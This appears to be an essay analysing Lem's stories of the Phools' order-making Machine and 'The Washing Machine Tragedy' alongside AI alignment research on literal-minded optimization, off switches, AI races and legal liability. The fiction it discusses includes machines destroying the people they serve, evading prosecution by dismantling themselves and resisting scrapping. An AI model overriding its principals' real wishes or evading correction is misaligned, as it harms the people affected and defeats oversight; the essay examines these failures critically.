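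Their illustration is a website that recommends content to its users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four scores can add up to no more than 100, so raising some scores can require lowering others. To add some starting numbers, suppose that revenue and engagement are at 1 each and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no score can fall below zero. The designer tells the system to raise revenue and engagement. On the way, it may pass through a state in which all four scores are 5. The total is then 20, the highest possible, and a designer who checked at that point would be delighted. But the system's own score, revenue plus engagement, is only 10, so it continues until those two are about 7.1 each and variety and well-being are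 zero. Its own score has then risen to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The Phools' case is similar, since the Machine's goals include order but not the Phools' lives. The scarce resource is the Phools' bodies, which cannot both wander in the woods and lie in a pattern. Food is so plentiful that it spills over the warehouse walls, so at first order and welfare do not compete, and feeding the labourers would have improved both. They compete only once the riots are over and the remaining disorder is people looking at flowers. The Machine removes even this disorder because the Plenum asked for perfection. The proof would not apply to a Machine with a goal it could finish, such as keeping riots below ten a year, because it would gain nothing by going further.

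The model's assumption of one person with one set of wishes also fits the planet badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's wishes to later work, but that problem accounts for much of the disaster among the Phools. Hunger ruined the labourers' lives long before it troubled anybody in the Plenum, so the two groups would have drawn up very different lists.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. One is to make the robot leave everything not on its list exactly as it was, so that every rise in its score is a real improvement. They admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has named. The Phools would have had a further problem, because hunger was not on the Machine's list either, and a Machine that kept everything unlisted as it was would not have relieved the famine.

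Another remedy is to let the person inspect the robot's work at regular intervals, and then change its list or switch it off. If the robot might wreck something precious for a trivial gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider a robot that wastes nothing, and gives up an unlisted good only when this frees resources for a listed one. The person lists whatever currently matters most to her, lets the robot take a small step, and writes a new list when her priorities change. Each step then leaves her better off if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to react and does not stop her from changing its goal. If the robot also follows the rule about leaving unlisted things alone, she can reach the best possible outcome, but this requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

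The change was not gradual, and the Plenum had no off switch for the machine. Even a working switch might not have saved the remaining labourers, because the people in charge inspected the results and found them acceptable.

### Literalism and other ways for a request to go wrong

The Machine looks like a clear case of literal-minded optimization, but other failures can lead to similar results and need different remedies. The simplest is a vague request. A customer who asks a barber for "something shorter" and gets a crew cut should have said how many centimetres. "Order" is also vague, and the Machine chose a meaning that the Plenum had not thought of. This explains why the Phools end up in patterns but not why they die, since a more precise definition would probably not have saved them. If the Plenum had defined order as obedience to the law or as an absence of riots, the discs would have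 met either definition, because they never disobey or riot.

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats every objective given to an AI system as a stand-in for the true one. In that broad sense, order is a proxy, and a poor one for what the labourers needed. The term fits less well in the narrower sense of a measurable stand-in, like exam marks for education. Nobody on the planet measures order, and the Machine produces real order, though of a kind nobody had wanted, rather than raising a figure while order itself gets worse.

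Everybody who states a goal leaves things out, so the Plenum's omissions are not a sufficient explanation either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system with drafting a contract. In both cases, people must put their intentions into terms that can guide someone else's behaviour, and there are limits to how well they can do this. *Law Informs Code* (2022) goes further, arguing that any explicit statement of goals will miss some that matter. A restaurant's job advertisement, for example, doesn't forbid the cook to poison the guests. A sensible cook uses common knowledge of what restaurants are for to fill such gaps, but a literal-minded one treats whatever the advertisement doesn't mention as unimportant.

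The Machine might also be filling the gaps out of spite. Malicious compliance means following an instruction to the letter because the result will hurt whoever gave it. For example, a clerk whose manager has told him to "print everything" may print forty thousand emails. Some of the Machine's behaviour supports this suspicion. It is rude to the Plenum, it says nothing to the crowd about discs, and its offer to collect people's neighbours is well suited to setting the survivors against one another. When the archpriest appeals to the will of their god, the Machine asks whether they could bring the god to the Palace as well.

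Even so, the text mostly suggests that the Machine is sincere. When the Plenum asks what it has done, it explains itself openly and with some pride. It guarantees its workmanship, says no more splendid future could be imagined for the planet, and thinks the god would probably like it too. After the night of denunciations, it tells the survivors to restrain themselves because it has run out of designs. It behaves like an artist annoyed by interruptions, whereas a spiteful machine would have enjoyed the panic and let it continue.

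The Machine understands the Phools well enough to hire bands, serve refreshments and keep the back wall shut until nightfall. It must have some idea that they would rather not be discs, since otherwise it could have announced the discs on the first day, but it gives this unstated wish no weight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a different case, in which AI systems harm people simply because they fail to understand the context of their instructions. The definition of literal-minded optimization covers the Machine too, because it requires only that a machine disregard what people have not said, whether or not it is aware of it. More intelligence would not have made the Machine respect the Phools' wish, and might have helped it find the trick with the neighbours sooner.

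The last possibility is that the Plenum really did ask for something terrible. It had already let the labourers starve, and when its members learned what had happened to them, they looked forward to peace on earth. The members may well have been sincere in saying they would never have committed such a crime themselves, but they plainly did not mind that it had happened. What the Machine did to the labourers, then, was not very far from what the Plenum wanted.

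The Machine departed from its masters' unstated wishes when it treated everybody alike. The Plenum had assumed that only other people would be put in order, and nobody thought to say so. A loyal official would have understood this without being told, which is a reason for the labourers not to want loyal officials either. The story's literalism is therefore clearest in the fate of the owners and priests. A Machine that understood its masters would not have been enough to save the labourers, because the masters' unstated wishes did not include the labourers' survival.

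### Wiener's fables and Lem's willing victims

Wiener (1960) gave a related warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, arguing that people may understand a machine's actions only long after it has finished them, when criticism is useless. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. His modern example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Seven years before Wiener's paper, Lem's New Machines had filled the Phools' warehouses in much the same way.

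Wiener counted the apprentice's story among many that assume magic is "literal-minded". Another is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants three wishes. Its new owner wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener thought that a machine trained on war games could similarly win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

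These fables describe different failures, although Wiener grouped them together. The apprentice wanted water, but the broom has no stopping point. The father gets exactly the sum he named but loses his son, whose safety he did not think to mention. A merely literal talisman, though, would have had no reason to kill the son, since a win at the races would have supplied the money just as well. The paw seems to choose the cruellest way of granting a wish, so it is closer to malicious compliance. The Machine has no stopping point, like the broom, but it does not favour cruel methods as the paw seems to.

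The moral of Wiener's article became famous, and *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces the effort to align AI systems with human values back to the article. It quotes his warning that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they should be sure that the purpose they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colourful imitation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Law Informs Code*, made a similar point in 2014 about the stories of the genie, the apprentice and Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

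In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that people had condemned sorcery as a sin because the sorcerer takes a power meant for good and uses it for his own advantage. He thought people who used automation for personal profit, or to unleash nuclear war, were committing the modern equivalent. This explanation fits the Plenum at least as well as the fables about careless wishes do. The Plenum's members wanted a Machine with great powers so that the owners could keep their factories and profits.

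In Wiener's fables, though, somebody always wants the trouble to stop. The apprentice is frightened, the father sends the ghost away, and the factory owner would gladly have stopped making bottles. Wiener compared people who can control a machine but do not know what it is doing to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. The last Phools do not have the excuse of ignorance, because the Machine has explained everything to them and they have had two days on the palace steps to think about it. Tichy's Phool tells him that the Machine has done the nation great service, and dies, if that is the right word, while defending it.

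This problem is harder than the one Wiener described. Feedback corrects an error only if something detects it, and here the Phools would have to do that. If they regard the discs as a success, no amount of information or time will make them intervene. Wiener's advice does not help much either, because a Phool on the steps could sincerely say that the Machine's purpose is the one he desires.

Most of the victims never approved of being turned into discs, because they did not know about the discs or had no choice. Full approval comes only from the handful on the steps, and the Machine had a large part in determining who they are, since most of those who might have objected are already discs lying in the fields. A poll of those on the steps would show overwhelming support for the Machine, even though no Phool had asked to become a disc before it was switched on.

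## The Washing Machine Tragedy and the race between manufacturers

In "The Washing Machine Tragedy", people buy machines to do the laundry, not to govern. The Phools, by contrast, held a ceremony to hand their planet over to a Machine they had ordered for the purpose. Tichy, just back from his eleventh voyage, follows the contest between two large manufacturers, Nuddlegg and Snodgrass, in the newspapers. Nuddlegg is called Newton in the published English translation, excerpted as Lem's *Competition* (2008).

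### From monograms to film stars

Tichy thinks Nuddlegg started the race with a washer that sorted the white laundry from the coloured, then washed, ironed, darned and hemmed it. The machine also embroidered the owner's monogram and stitched uplifting mottoes on the towels, one of which, in English, is "The early robot catches the oilcan". Snodgrass replied with a washer that composed four-line verses to embroider, suited to the customer's level of culture. Nuddlegg's next model embroidered sonnets, and Snodgrass's next one kept the family talking during breaks in the television programme.

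At this point Nuddlegg tried to stop. It took out full-page advertisements showing a washer with bulging eyes and an ugly sneer. "Do you want your washing-machine to be smarter than you?" the firm asked, and answered with an emphatic no. Snodgrass ignored the advertisements and in the next quarter brought out a washer that also did the children's homework, made economic forecasts for the head of the family and gave Freudian interpretations of everyone's dreams. Nuddlegg dropped its campaign and launched the Superbard, which recited poetry in a beautiful contralto, sang lullabies, sat babies on the potty and paid compliments to ladies.

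Snodgrass then made its one commercial mistake, a lecturing washer that promised to turn its owner into an Einstein. Hardly anybody wanted it, and business fell by 35 per cent in a quarter. When industrial spies reported that Nuddlegg was preparing a dancing washer, Snodgrass feared ruin. It paid $350,000 for the necessary rights and built a platinum-blonde washer for bachelors with the figure of the film star Mayne Jansfield, followed by a black one modelled on Phirley McPhaine. Sales rose by 87 per cent. Nuddlegg appealed to Congress, to public opinion, and to the League of Virgins and Matrons. But Snodgrass kept supplying shops with ever more attractive washers of both sexes, so Nuddlegg gave in and began making them to order from photographs that customers sent in.

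By now the washers were teaching children bad language, corrupting the young and having affairs with husbands and wives. The few remaining rival manufacturers protested that Mayne and Phirley betrayed the ideals of automatic washing, which was supposed to strengthen family life. They pointed out that such a machine held only a dozen handkerchiefs or a pillowcase, because equipment unrelated to washing filled the rest of it. (The capacity is one pillowcase in the Hungarian translation, *Mosógéptragédia*, and two in the Spanish.) The public took no notice, and many people even gave up television for their washers.

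The machines could now act on their own initiative, and some turned to crime. Congress decided to intervene in the chaos of free competition. While it was still deliberating, shops filled with irresistible wringers, genius floor polishers and the Shotomatic, an armoured washer supposedly made for children playing at Indians. After a small alteration, the Shotomatic could destroy any target with continuous fire.

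### Why neither firm stops

*Competitive escalation* is a race in which each rival responds sensibly to the other, but the result is one neither wanted. Invented profit figures can show how such a race works, since Lem gives none. Suppose the two firms together make $20 million in profit from washers each quarter, before the cost of new features. If their models are equally clever, each firm gets $10 million. If one firm's model is cleverer, that firm gets $15 million and its rival gets $5 million. Adding intelligence costs $3 million. The table shows each firm's profit after that cost, in millions of dollars, with Nuddlegg's first.

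| | Snodgrass holds back | Snodgrass adds intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuddlegg holds back** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Nuddlegg adds intelligence** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If Snodgrass holds back, Nuddlegg earns 12 by adding intelligence and 10 by holding back. If Snodgrass adds intelligence, Nuddlegg earns 7 by doing the same and 5 by holding back. Nuddlegg therefore does better by adding intelligence whatever Snodgrass does, and the same is true for Snodgrass. They each end up with 7 when they could both have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern among AI developers. One company cuts safety testing to launch sooner, the others match it, and they all spend less on safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same places in the race.

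But the firms compete every quarter, which makes a truce possible. Each could promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to add intelligence forever if the other cheats. Cheating would then gain a firm $2 million at once (12 instead of 10) and lose it $3 million in every later quarter (7 instead of 10). If a firm values a dollar next quarter at *d* dollars today, the later losses add up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*) million dollars. This at least cancels the $2 million gain whenever *d* is 0.4 or more, so even a rather impatient firm should keep the promise.

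Several things in the story hinder a bargain between the two firms. Nuddlegg addresses its advertisement to the public and, as far as Tichy reports, never proposes anything to Snodgrass. The firms develop their models in secret and learn of each other's plans from spies, so neither could easily check whether the other was keeping a bargain. And after losing 35 per cent of its business in one quarter, Snodgrass can't give much weight to profits two years away.

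A consumer revolt would have worked without any agreement between the firms, and buyers do rebel once, against the lecturing washer. But they object because it is dull, and Snodgrass responds with a more seductive machine. Nuddlegg's advertisement fails for a related reason, since it warns people off something they enjoy and offers them only the feeling of being smarter than their washing machines. Later, the people with the most reason to complain are often not the buyers. A man who buys a Mayne, for example, is satisfied with it even if his wife objects.

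The table may also overstate how much the race hurt the manufacturers. Later in the story Nuddlegg's business is flourishing, and it has become the first firm to give washing machines 30 per cent of the seats on its board. Somebody who already owns a working washer may still want a Mayne, so the race could enlarge the market as well as divide it. If both firms earned 11 when both added intelligence, they would have no reason to want a truce, and only everybody else would be worse off. Nuddlegg's early attempts to stop the race suggest that it began as a dilemma for the firms, though it may not have remained one.

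Several large companies eventually make a secret pact to restrict the supply of spare parts, because the machines have begun to produce offspring and neither the "de-eroticizers" nor the disc brakes that both firms sell can prevent it. Soon lame, stuttering and paralysed appliances are queuing outside the shops, and a peaceful robot that goes out after dark risks being dismantled by robbers. Illegal parts factories spring up, partly with money from the washing machines' own associations. The machines picket Congress to demand that it enforce the antitrust laws against the manufacturers. Had the manufacturers agreed earlier not to build washers that write sonnets, they might have broken the same laws, which generally forbid rivals to agree to hold back a better product.

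### A washing machine that hardly washes

The dozen handkerchiefs are the story's best example of *purpose drift*, in which a device loses its original function as it is improved for other reasons. Nobody at Snodgrass decides to stop making washing machines, but each new feature takes up a little room or some of the engineers' attention. These features sell better than improved washing would have, because the machines already got laundry clean when the race began.

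The washers fail because they lose their objective, whereas the Phools' Machine pursues its objective of order so strictly that it turns the Phools into discs. The Plenum might have saved its people with a better-worded commission, or at least a more modest one, but the washers have no commission to reword. A rule that every washer must hold five kilos of laundry would have preserved the washing, but a bigger Mayne could have met it and broken up just as many marriages.

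The two stories look more alike if the firm, rather than the appliance, is treated as having the goal. Nuddlegg and Snodgrass pursue sales throughout. At first, sales are a fair proxy for how well a washer serves the household, because a family that wants clean sheets will buy the machine that cleans them. They become a poor proxy once the buyer's wishes conflict with the household's interests. The firms are still less single-minded than the Machine, since Nuddlegg at least tries to stop.

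In the early rounds, engineers at the firms design every improvement, from monograms to the Superbard. After the lecturing washer, buyers have more influence on the design. The story's only two sales figures, a fall of 35 per cent and a rise of 87 per cent, record what buyers rejected and what they chose, and later models follow those choices. By the time customers are sending in photographs, they are practically specifying the design themselves. Buyers lose the washing function without wanting to, much as dog breeders who keep choosing the flattest faces can end up with animals that struggle to breathe.

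The machines change themselves only later, and only to a limited extent. A washer that joins a gang behaves differently, but its construction stays the same. The clear cases are the machines' offspring, which the manufacturers apparently did not foresee as a result of constant improvement, and Nuddlegg's own Wash-o-matic, which invents and patents a way of making spare parts from substitute materials. These machines multiply and repair themselves, but Lem does not show them making themselves cleverer. Their seats on Nuddlegg's board give them some say in what the firm builds next, but by then people have already made them more than intelligent enough to cause trouble.

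### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this sort of race mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

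A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

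With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams reduce their enmity to one half, the risk falls to zero. These figures are not forecasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Putting 72 fully hostile teams into the formula gives a risk of nearly 99 per cent, but most of those programmes had no realistic chance of coming first.

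More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and with two fully hostile teams and μ = 1 the risk rises from a half to two thirds. Lem's spies have a similar effect, since the report of the dancing washer helps push Snodgrass into its most reckless step, along with the company's disastrous quarter. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals who discover they are close may cut corners, while those who discover they are far apart may ease off. But ignorance also does harm when rivals are trying to keep a truce. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that when two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

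The model fits the gradual escalation in Lem's plot. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by repeatedly lowering their safety a little in response to each other. The model fits other parts of the plot badly. Its race has a finish and one winner, whereas Nuddlegg and Snodgrass start again every quarter. Its teams also know about the danger and accept it to win, while nobody at Snodgrass seems to have considered that a washer able to discuss television might one day join a gang. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams. A merger would have ended the competition over features such as embroidered verse, but it might not have prevented Mayne, who would have made money for a monopolist too.

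### What people at AI companies said in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei argued that even if every company in democratic countries slowed down together, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Quartz summarized his position as being that the prize is so glittering that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it.

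Some OpenAI employees drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same situation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao as saying in July, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao warned that governments afraid of falling behind could come to tolerate catastrophic risks. Neither view was company policy. Against these views, Axios cited the fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand China the lead, and the roughly 40 per cent of the stock market that depended on expectations about AI.

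Lem's manufacturers had an advantage because a single Congress, though too slow, could make law for both of them. In the situation Amodei describes, no government has authority over all the competitors. But "cannot slow down alone" sometimes means "would lose money by slowing down alone". In the table above, a firm that holds back while its rival races earns 5 instead of 7, a loss it can survive. A company that expected to lose all its investors would have a better excuse for not slowing down.

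The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong comparison, because it leaves out the danger to the racers themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that the risks make racing against a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier, concluding that a catastrophe that would strike everyone does not affect how each side compares its options, so the fear of being overtaken determines what they choose.

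A firm's best choice can depend on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose each firm that adds intelligence does $3 million of expected damage to both firms. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 12 − 3 = 9 by adding intelligence, which is less than the 10 it gets by holding back. If its rival adds intelligence, it gets 7 − 6 = 1 by adding and 5 − 3 = 2 by holding back. Both firms should therefore hold back, whatever the other does. Now suppose the expected damage to each firm is $6 million, whether one or both race. If its rival holds back, a firm should still hold back, because adding brings only 6. If its rival adds, the firm should add too, because it gets 1 by adding and −1 by holding back.

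In this last case each firm wants to stop if it can be sure the other will, and to race if it can't. This is closer to what Gao was asking for than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that offered to slow down if others did would be planning to cheat. It also makes trust more important. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its own race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies. Such an agreement can be enough for companies that only need reassurance about one another, but it will not restrain companies that would rather race whatever the others do.

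### What buyers can reward

A defender of competition can fairly point out that it greatly benefited Lem's households before it produced Mayne. The first washers ironed, darned and hemmed, and no government ministry would have produced them so quickly. Competition can also reward safety. A manufacturer whose washers flood kitchens will lose customers to safer rivals, and a company whose AI system deletes its clients' files can expect much the same. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows for this argument, because in its simplest case every team chooses complete safety when skill matters enough compared with cutting corners (μ is at least *en*).

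But buyers reward only what they can notice and care about. They could have discovered the missing washing capacity by opening the machine's door, and the smaller manufacturers told them about it. They still bought the machines because they no longer wanted them chiefly for washing. The danger to other people was harder to see in the shop, and it fell mostly on those who had no part in the sale, such as spouses, neighbours' children and anyone in the street when a Shotomatic went off. Unlike a customer whose washer ruins his shirts, a passer-by can't respond by returning the machine.

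## Intelligent appliances and the failure of the law

A person shot at by a washing machine can still go to court, and the second half of the story concerns how the courts and Congress handle such cases. It begins with a street battle between the Struzelli gang and the gang of Phums Byron, the terror of Manhattan. The Empire State Building blows up, and the two sides lose more than 120 heavily armed kitchen appliances. Congress then starts to legislate. Lem names each new law after its sponsors and adds more names to the title each time the law fails and Congress amends it.

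### A law with thirteen names

Senator Mac Flacon's Act frees owners from responsibility for crimes that their intelligent appliances commit without their knowledge or consent. The idea is reasonable, since a man who is asleep while his washing machine robs a bank is not guilty of the robbery. But owners start making secret agreements with their machines to commit crimes, then tell the court they knew nothing about them.

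Congress then passes the Mac Flacon–Glumbkin Act, which gives the machines limited *legal personhood*, the ability to hold legal rights and duties, mainly so that courts can punish them. Sentences of forced laundry or floor-polishing start at five years and go up to 250 in the Hungarian translation and fifty in the Spanish. Courts can also withhold lubricant or order a short circuit. A man called Humperlson responds by taking his washer apart before its trial for robbery, so the court has to try a heap of wire and coils. Congress makes it a crime to alter an electronic brain that is facing prosecution.

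Hindendrupl's machine commits its crimes without its owner's help. It wears his suits, promises to marry various women and swindles them out of their money. When detectives catch it, it dismantles itself in front of them, which erases its memory of the crimes, so it cannot be punished. The next amendment sends any brain that does this to be scrapped. Even machines with an instinct for self-preservation are not deterred, because their accomplices buy the scrap and rebuild them. A congressional committee approves a ban on resurrection, but Senator Guggenshyne blocks it, and soon afterwards he turns out to be a washing machine. From then on, every member of Congress is tapped with a two-and-a-half-pound iron hammer before each session.

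Murderson's washer tears up his shirts, borrows money by telephone in his name, and invites the neighbours' floor polishers in to see a stamp collection. An engineer certifies that it has spells of insanity in which it believes it is human. The court's experts agree, and the court acquits it. The washer then pulls out a Luger and kills a prosecutor who had demanded that it be short-circuited. It is soon out on bail. Nobody can charge it because the court has found it insane, and it can't be committed because no asylum takes washing machines. Congress founds asylums that do, but by then the case has created a huge demand for insane machines, and firms are building defective ones on purpose, such as Nuddlegg's Sadomastic, which can give or take a beating.

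The sane machines use their new status to exercise constitutional rights. They form a League for Electric Equality and hold a Miss Universe contest for washing machines. Congress begins taking rights away again and finally passes an Act, carrying thirteen names, that makes every intelligent appliance somebody's property.

| Legal step | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Flacon Act | Spare owners who knew nothing of the crime | Owners plot with their machines and go free |
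| Glumbkin's amendment | Punish the machine itself | An owner dismantles the accused |
| Ramphorney's amendment | Stop tampering with accused machines | A machine dismantles itself |
| Hmurling and Piaffka's amendment | Scrap machines that do so | Accomplices buy the scrap and rebuild them |
| Ban on resurrection | Stop the rebuilding | A senator who is a washing machine blocks it |
| Snowman and Fitolis's amendment | Confine insane machines | Asylums open, but firms already make insane machines to order |
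| Groggerner's and Caropka's bans | Deny machines real estate and artistic copyright | Machines publish under the names of hired writers |
| The thirteen-name Act | Make machines and their offspring human property | Rich machines hide behind human companies |

A court has to decide what something is before it knows which rules apply, since things have owners, persons have rights and duties, and states have treaties. The police charge Humperlson's washer as a defendant, but it is a pile of parts by the time the trial opens. Hindendrupl's goes from suspect to scrap in a few minutes, and machines of its kind can change back. Congress needs months to pass a statute, while a machine can change category in an afternoon. Murderson's case is stranger, because the court considered a washing machine insane for believing it was human after Congress had already granted washing machines a kind of personhood.

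The law fails partly because Congress is slow, but also because each amendment forbids the latest trick without removing the reason for it. A faster Congress would have reached the thirteen-name Act sooner, but with much the same gaps.

### Crimes without a culprit

The first Act does more harm than any of the amendments because Congress excuses the owner and leaves only the machine to blame. Unlike an owner, a machine can be dismantled and come back from the scrapyard, so it is hard to hold liable, which is why most of the later dodges work. If owners had remained liable whatever they knew, Humperlson would have gained little by taking his washer apart.

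That rule would be hard on honest owners, who could not have foreseen what their washers would do. It makes more sense to hold the manufacturers liable, because they chose to put the intelligence in and could take it out. Yet none of the statutes Tichy describes puts a duty on Nuddlegg or Snodgrass. Suppose one washer in a thousand commits a robbery that costs its victims $1 million. The expected damage is $1,000 per washer. If Snodgrass has to pay, it must add about $1,000 to the price or build a washer that doesn't rob people. If only the washer is liable, and it owns nothing, the victims bear the whole loss and Snodgrass has no reason to change the design.

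In February 2017 the European Parliament seriously considered something like Glumbkin's amendment. Its resolution on civil law rules for robotics asked the European Commission to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament was concerned that a robot that learns from experience may do harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's mistake. The resolution did not bind the Commission, and it presented electronic personhood as a long-term possibility alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

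More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics protested in an open letter in 2018, arguing that the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also thought no existing kind of personhood would fit. Treating robots as legal persons in the way humans are would give them human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay. Corporate personhood would require people to represent and direct the robots, and those people could already be held liable. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who signed the letter, saw the proposal as a way for manufacturers to escape responsibility.

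The experts had the stronger argument. Electronic persons would have needed insurance or a fund before they could pay anybody, and a legislature can require either without making the robot a person. Many countries already require drivers to insure their cars without giving the cars rights. In 2020 the Parliament itself adopted a resolution on AI liability stating that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

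Lawmakers have since moved further from Mac Flacon. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for its defects. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so a victim may still receive no compensation.

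### The man in the nebula

Katody Mattrass, a self-taught philosopher, poses a harder problem for Lem's lawmakers than the washing machines do. He teaches that God made humanity as scaffolding for building electronic brains, and that humanity's survival is a misunderstanding now that they exist. His followers establish an order devoted to electronic contemplation, and they shelter robots in trouble. Mattrass wants to free the robots altogether. He consults several eminent lawyers, buys a spaceship and leaves for the Crab Nebula.

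On 29 August the newspapers report an object in space, measuring 520 miles by 80 by 37, doing the breaststroke. A police patrol finds a gigantic man, who waves and turns his back. Speaking in chorus over the radio, he explains that he is the former Katody Mattrass. He has turned himself into robots, partly using local materials, and intends to keep multiplying because it suits him. The patrol commander hides behind some meteors and watches the giant divide into human-sized pieces, which then gather into a small planet. Asked whether he is a robot or a man, Mattrass replies that he can't be a robot, since he comes from a man, and can't be a man, since he has rebuilt himself as robots.

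The State Department decides to stop him but can't work out what to call him. Electronic brains count as movable property, Lem explains, even if they have no legs. Heavenly bodies count as immovable property, even though they move. The Department's lawyers try one classification after another:

1. Mattrass killed himself by becoming robots, so the robots are his estate. Since he has no heirs, they belong to the Treasury. His lawyer replies that the Department itself calls the robots his continuation, and a man who continues has not killed himself. A bailiff may no more seize them than a man's gold teeth.
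2. A living man cannot consist of lifeless parts. The lawyer produces a statement from Harvard physicists that all living things consist of lifeless atoms.
3. The robots are his products, then. The lawyer says they are his children, and names an electronics engineer, Melania Fortinbrass, as their mother.
4. Conceiving a child differs from programming a robot. The lawyer says parents program children too, and demands an exact account of how to conceive one in accordance with the law.

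The Department's illustrated answer, the Pink Book, is mostly the work of an eighty-nine-year-old obstetrician. Mattrass's lawyer objects that the obstetrician has probably forgotten the essentials and is relying on hearsay. Sworn statements from mothers and fathers don't help, because they disagree about the opening stages. An appeal to the Bible fails because God made Eve from a single spare part and nobody calls her a robot. Finally the Department charges Mattrass, as a robot or robots, with illegal possession of a planet. His lawyer sends the whole file to the Supreme Court and points out that, according to the Department's papers taken together, his client is his own father, his own son and a celestial body.

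Each of the Department's arguments is plausible, but they can't all be true. The Department wants to prevent a precedent and looks for a classification that will let it do so. It never identifies anyone whom Mattrass has harmed. His lawyer does much the same for the other side, first calling the robots parts of his client's body and then his client's children, but he only has to show that the Department has no case.

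### Personhood without a boundary

A legal person can have some rights without having all of them. A company can own land and sue its debtors, but it can't vote or marry. Legal personhood also doesn't require a mind. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed guardians to speak for it. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in *Etyka robotów w bajkach*, a study of robot ethics, reports an essay in which Lem called machines mere "processors" that have no personality and will probably never think as people do. Companies have no personality in that sense either, so the lack of one doesn't by itself prevent machines from being legal persons.

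Lem's Congress therefore had a workable model for limited personhood and applied it badly. It meant to give the machines duties a court could enforce, but found that they had also acquired rights. It then took away their property and left them liable to punishment. Under American slave law, too, courts tried slaves for crimes while their owners bought and sold them. A 1662 Virginia statute gave a child its mother's status, much as the thirteen-name Act gives a washer's offspring to the parents' owners. Lem does not mention slavery here, and the resemblance may be accidental.

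The law in the story also has no clear boundary for what counts as one person. At the lawyers' conference that ends the story, a speaker called Milger calculates that Mattrass now exists in about three hundred thousand copies but is still one man. If he is fined $100 for loitering, it is unclear whether he owes $100 or $30 million. An AI system that a firm runs in thousands of copies would raise the same problem. If one copy signed a contract, calling the system a person would not settle whether the others had signed it too.

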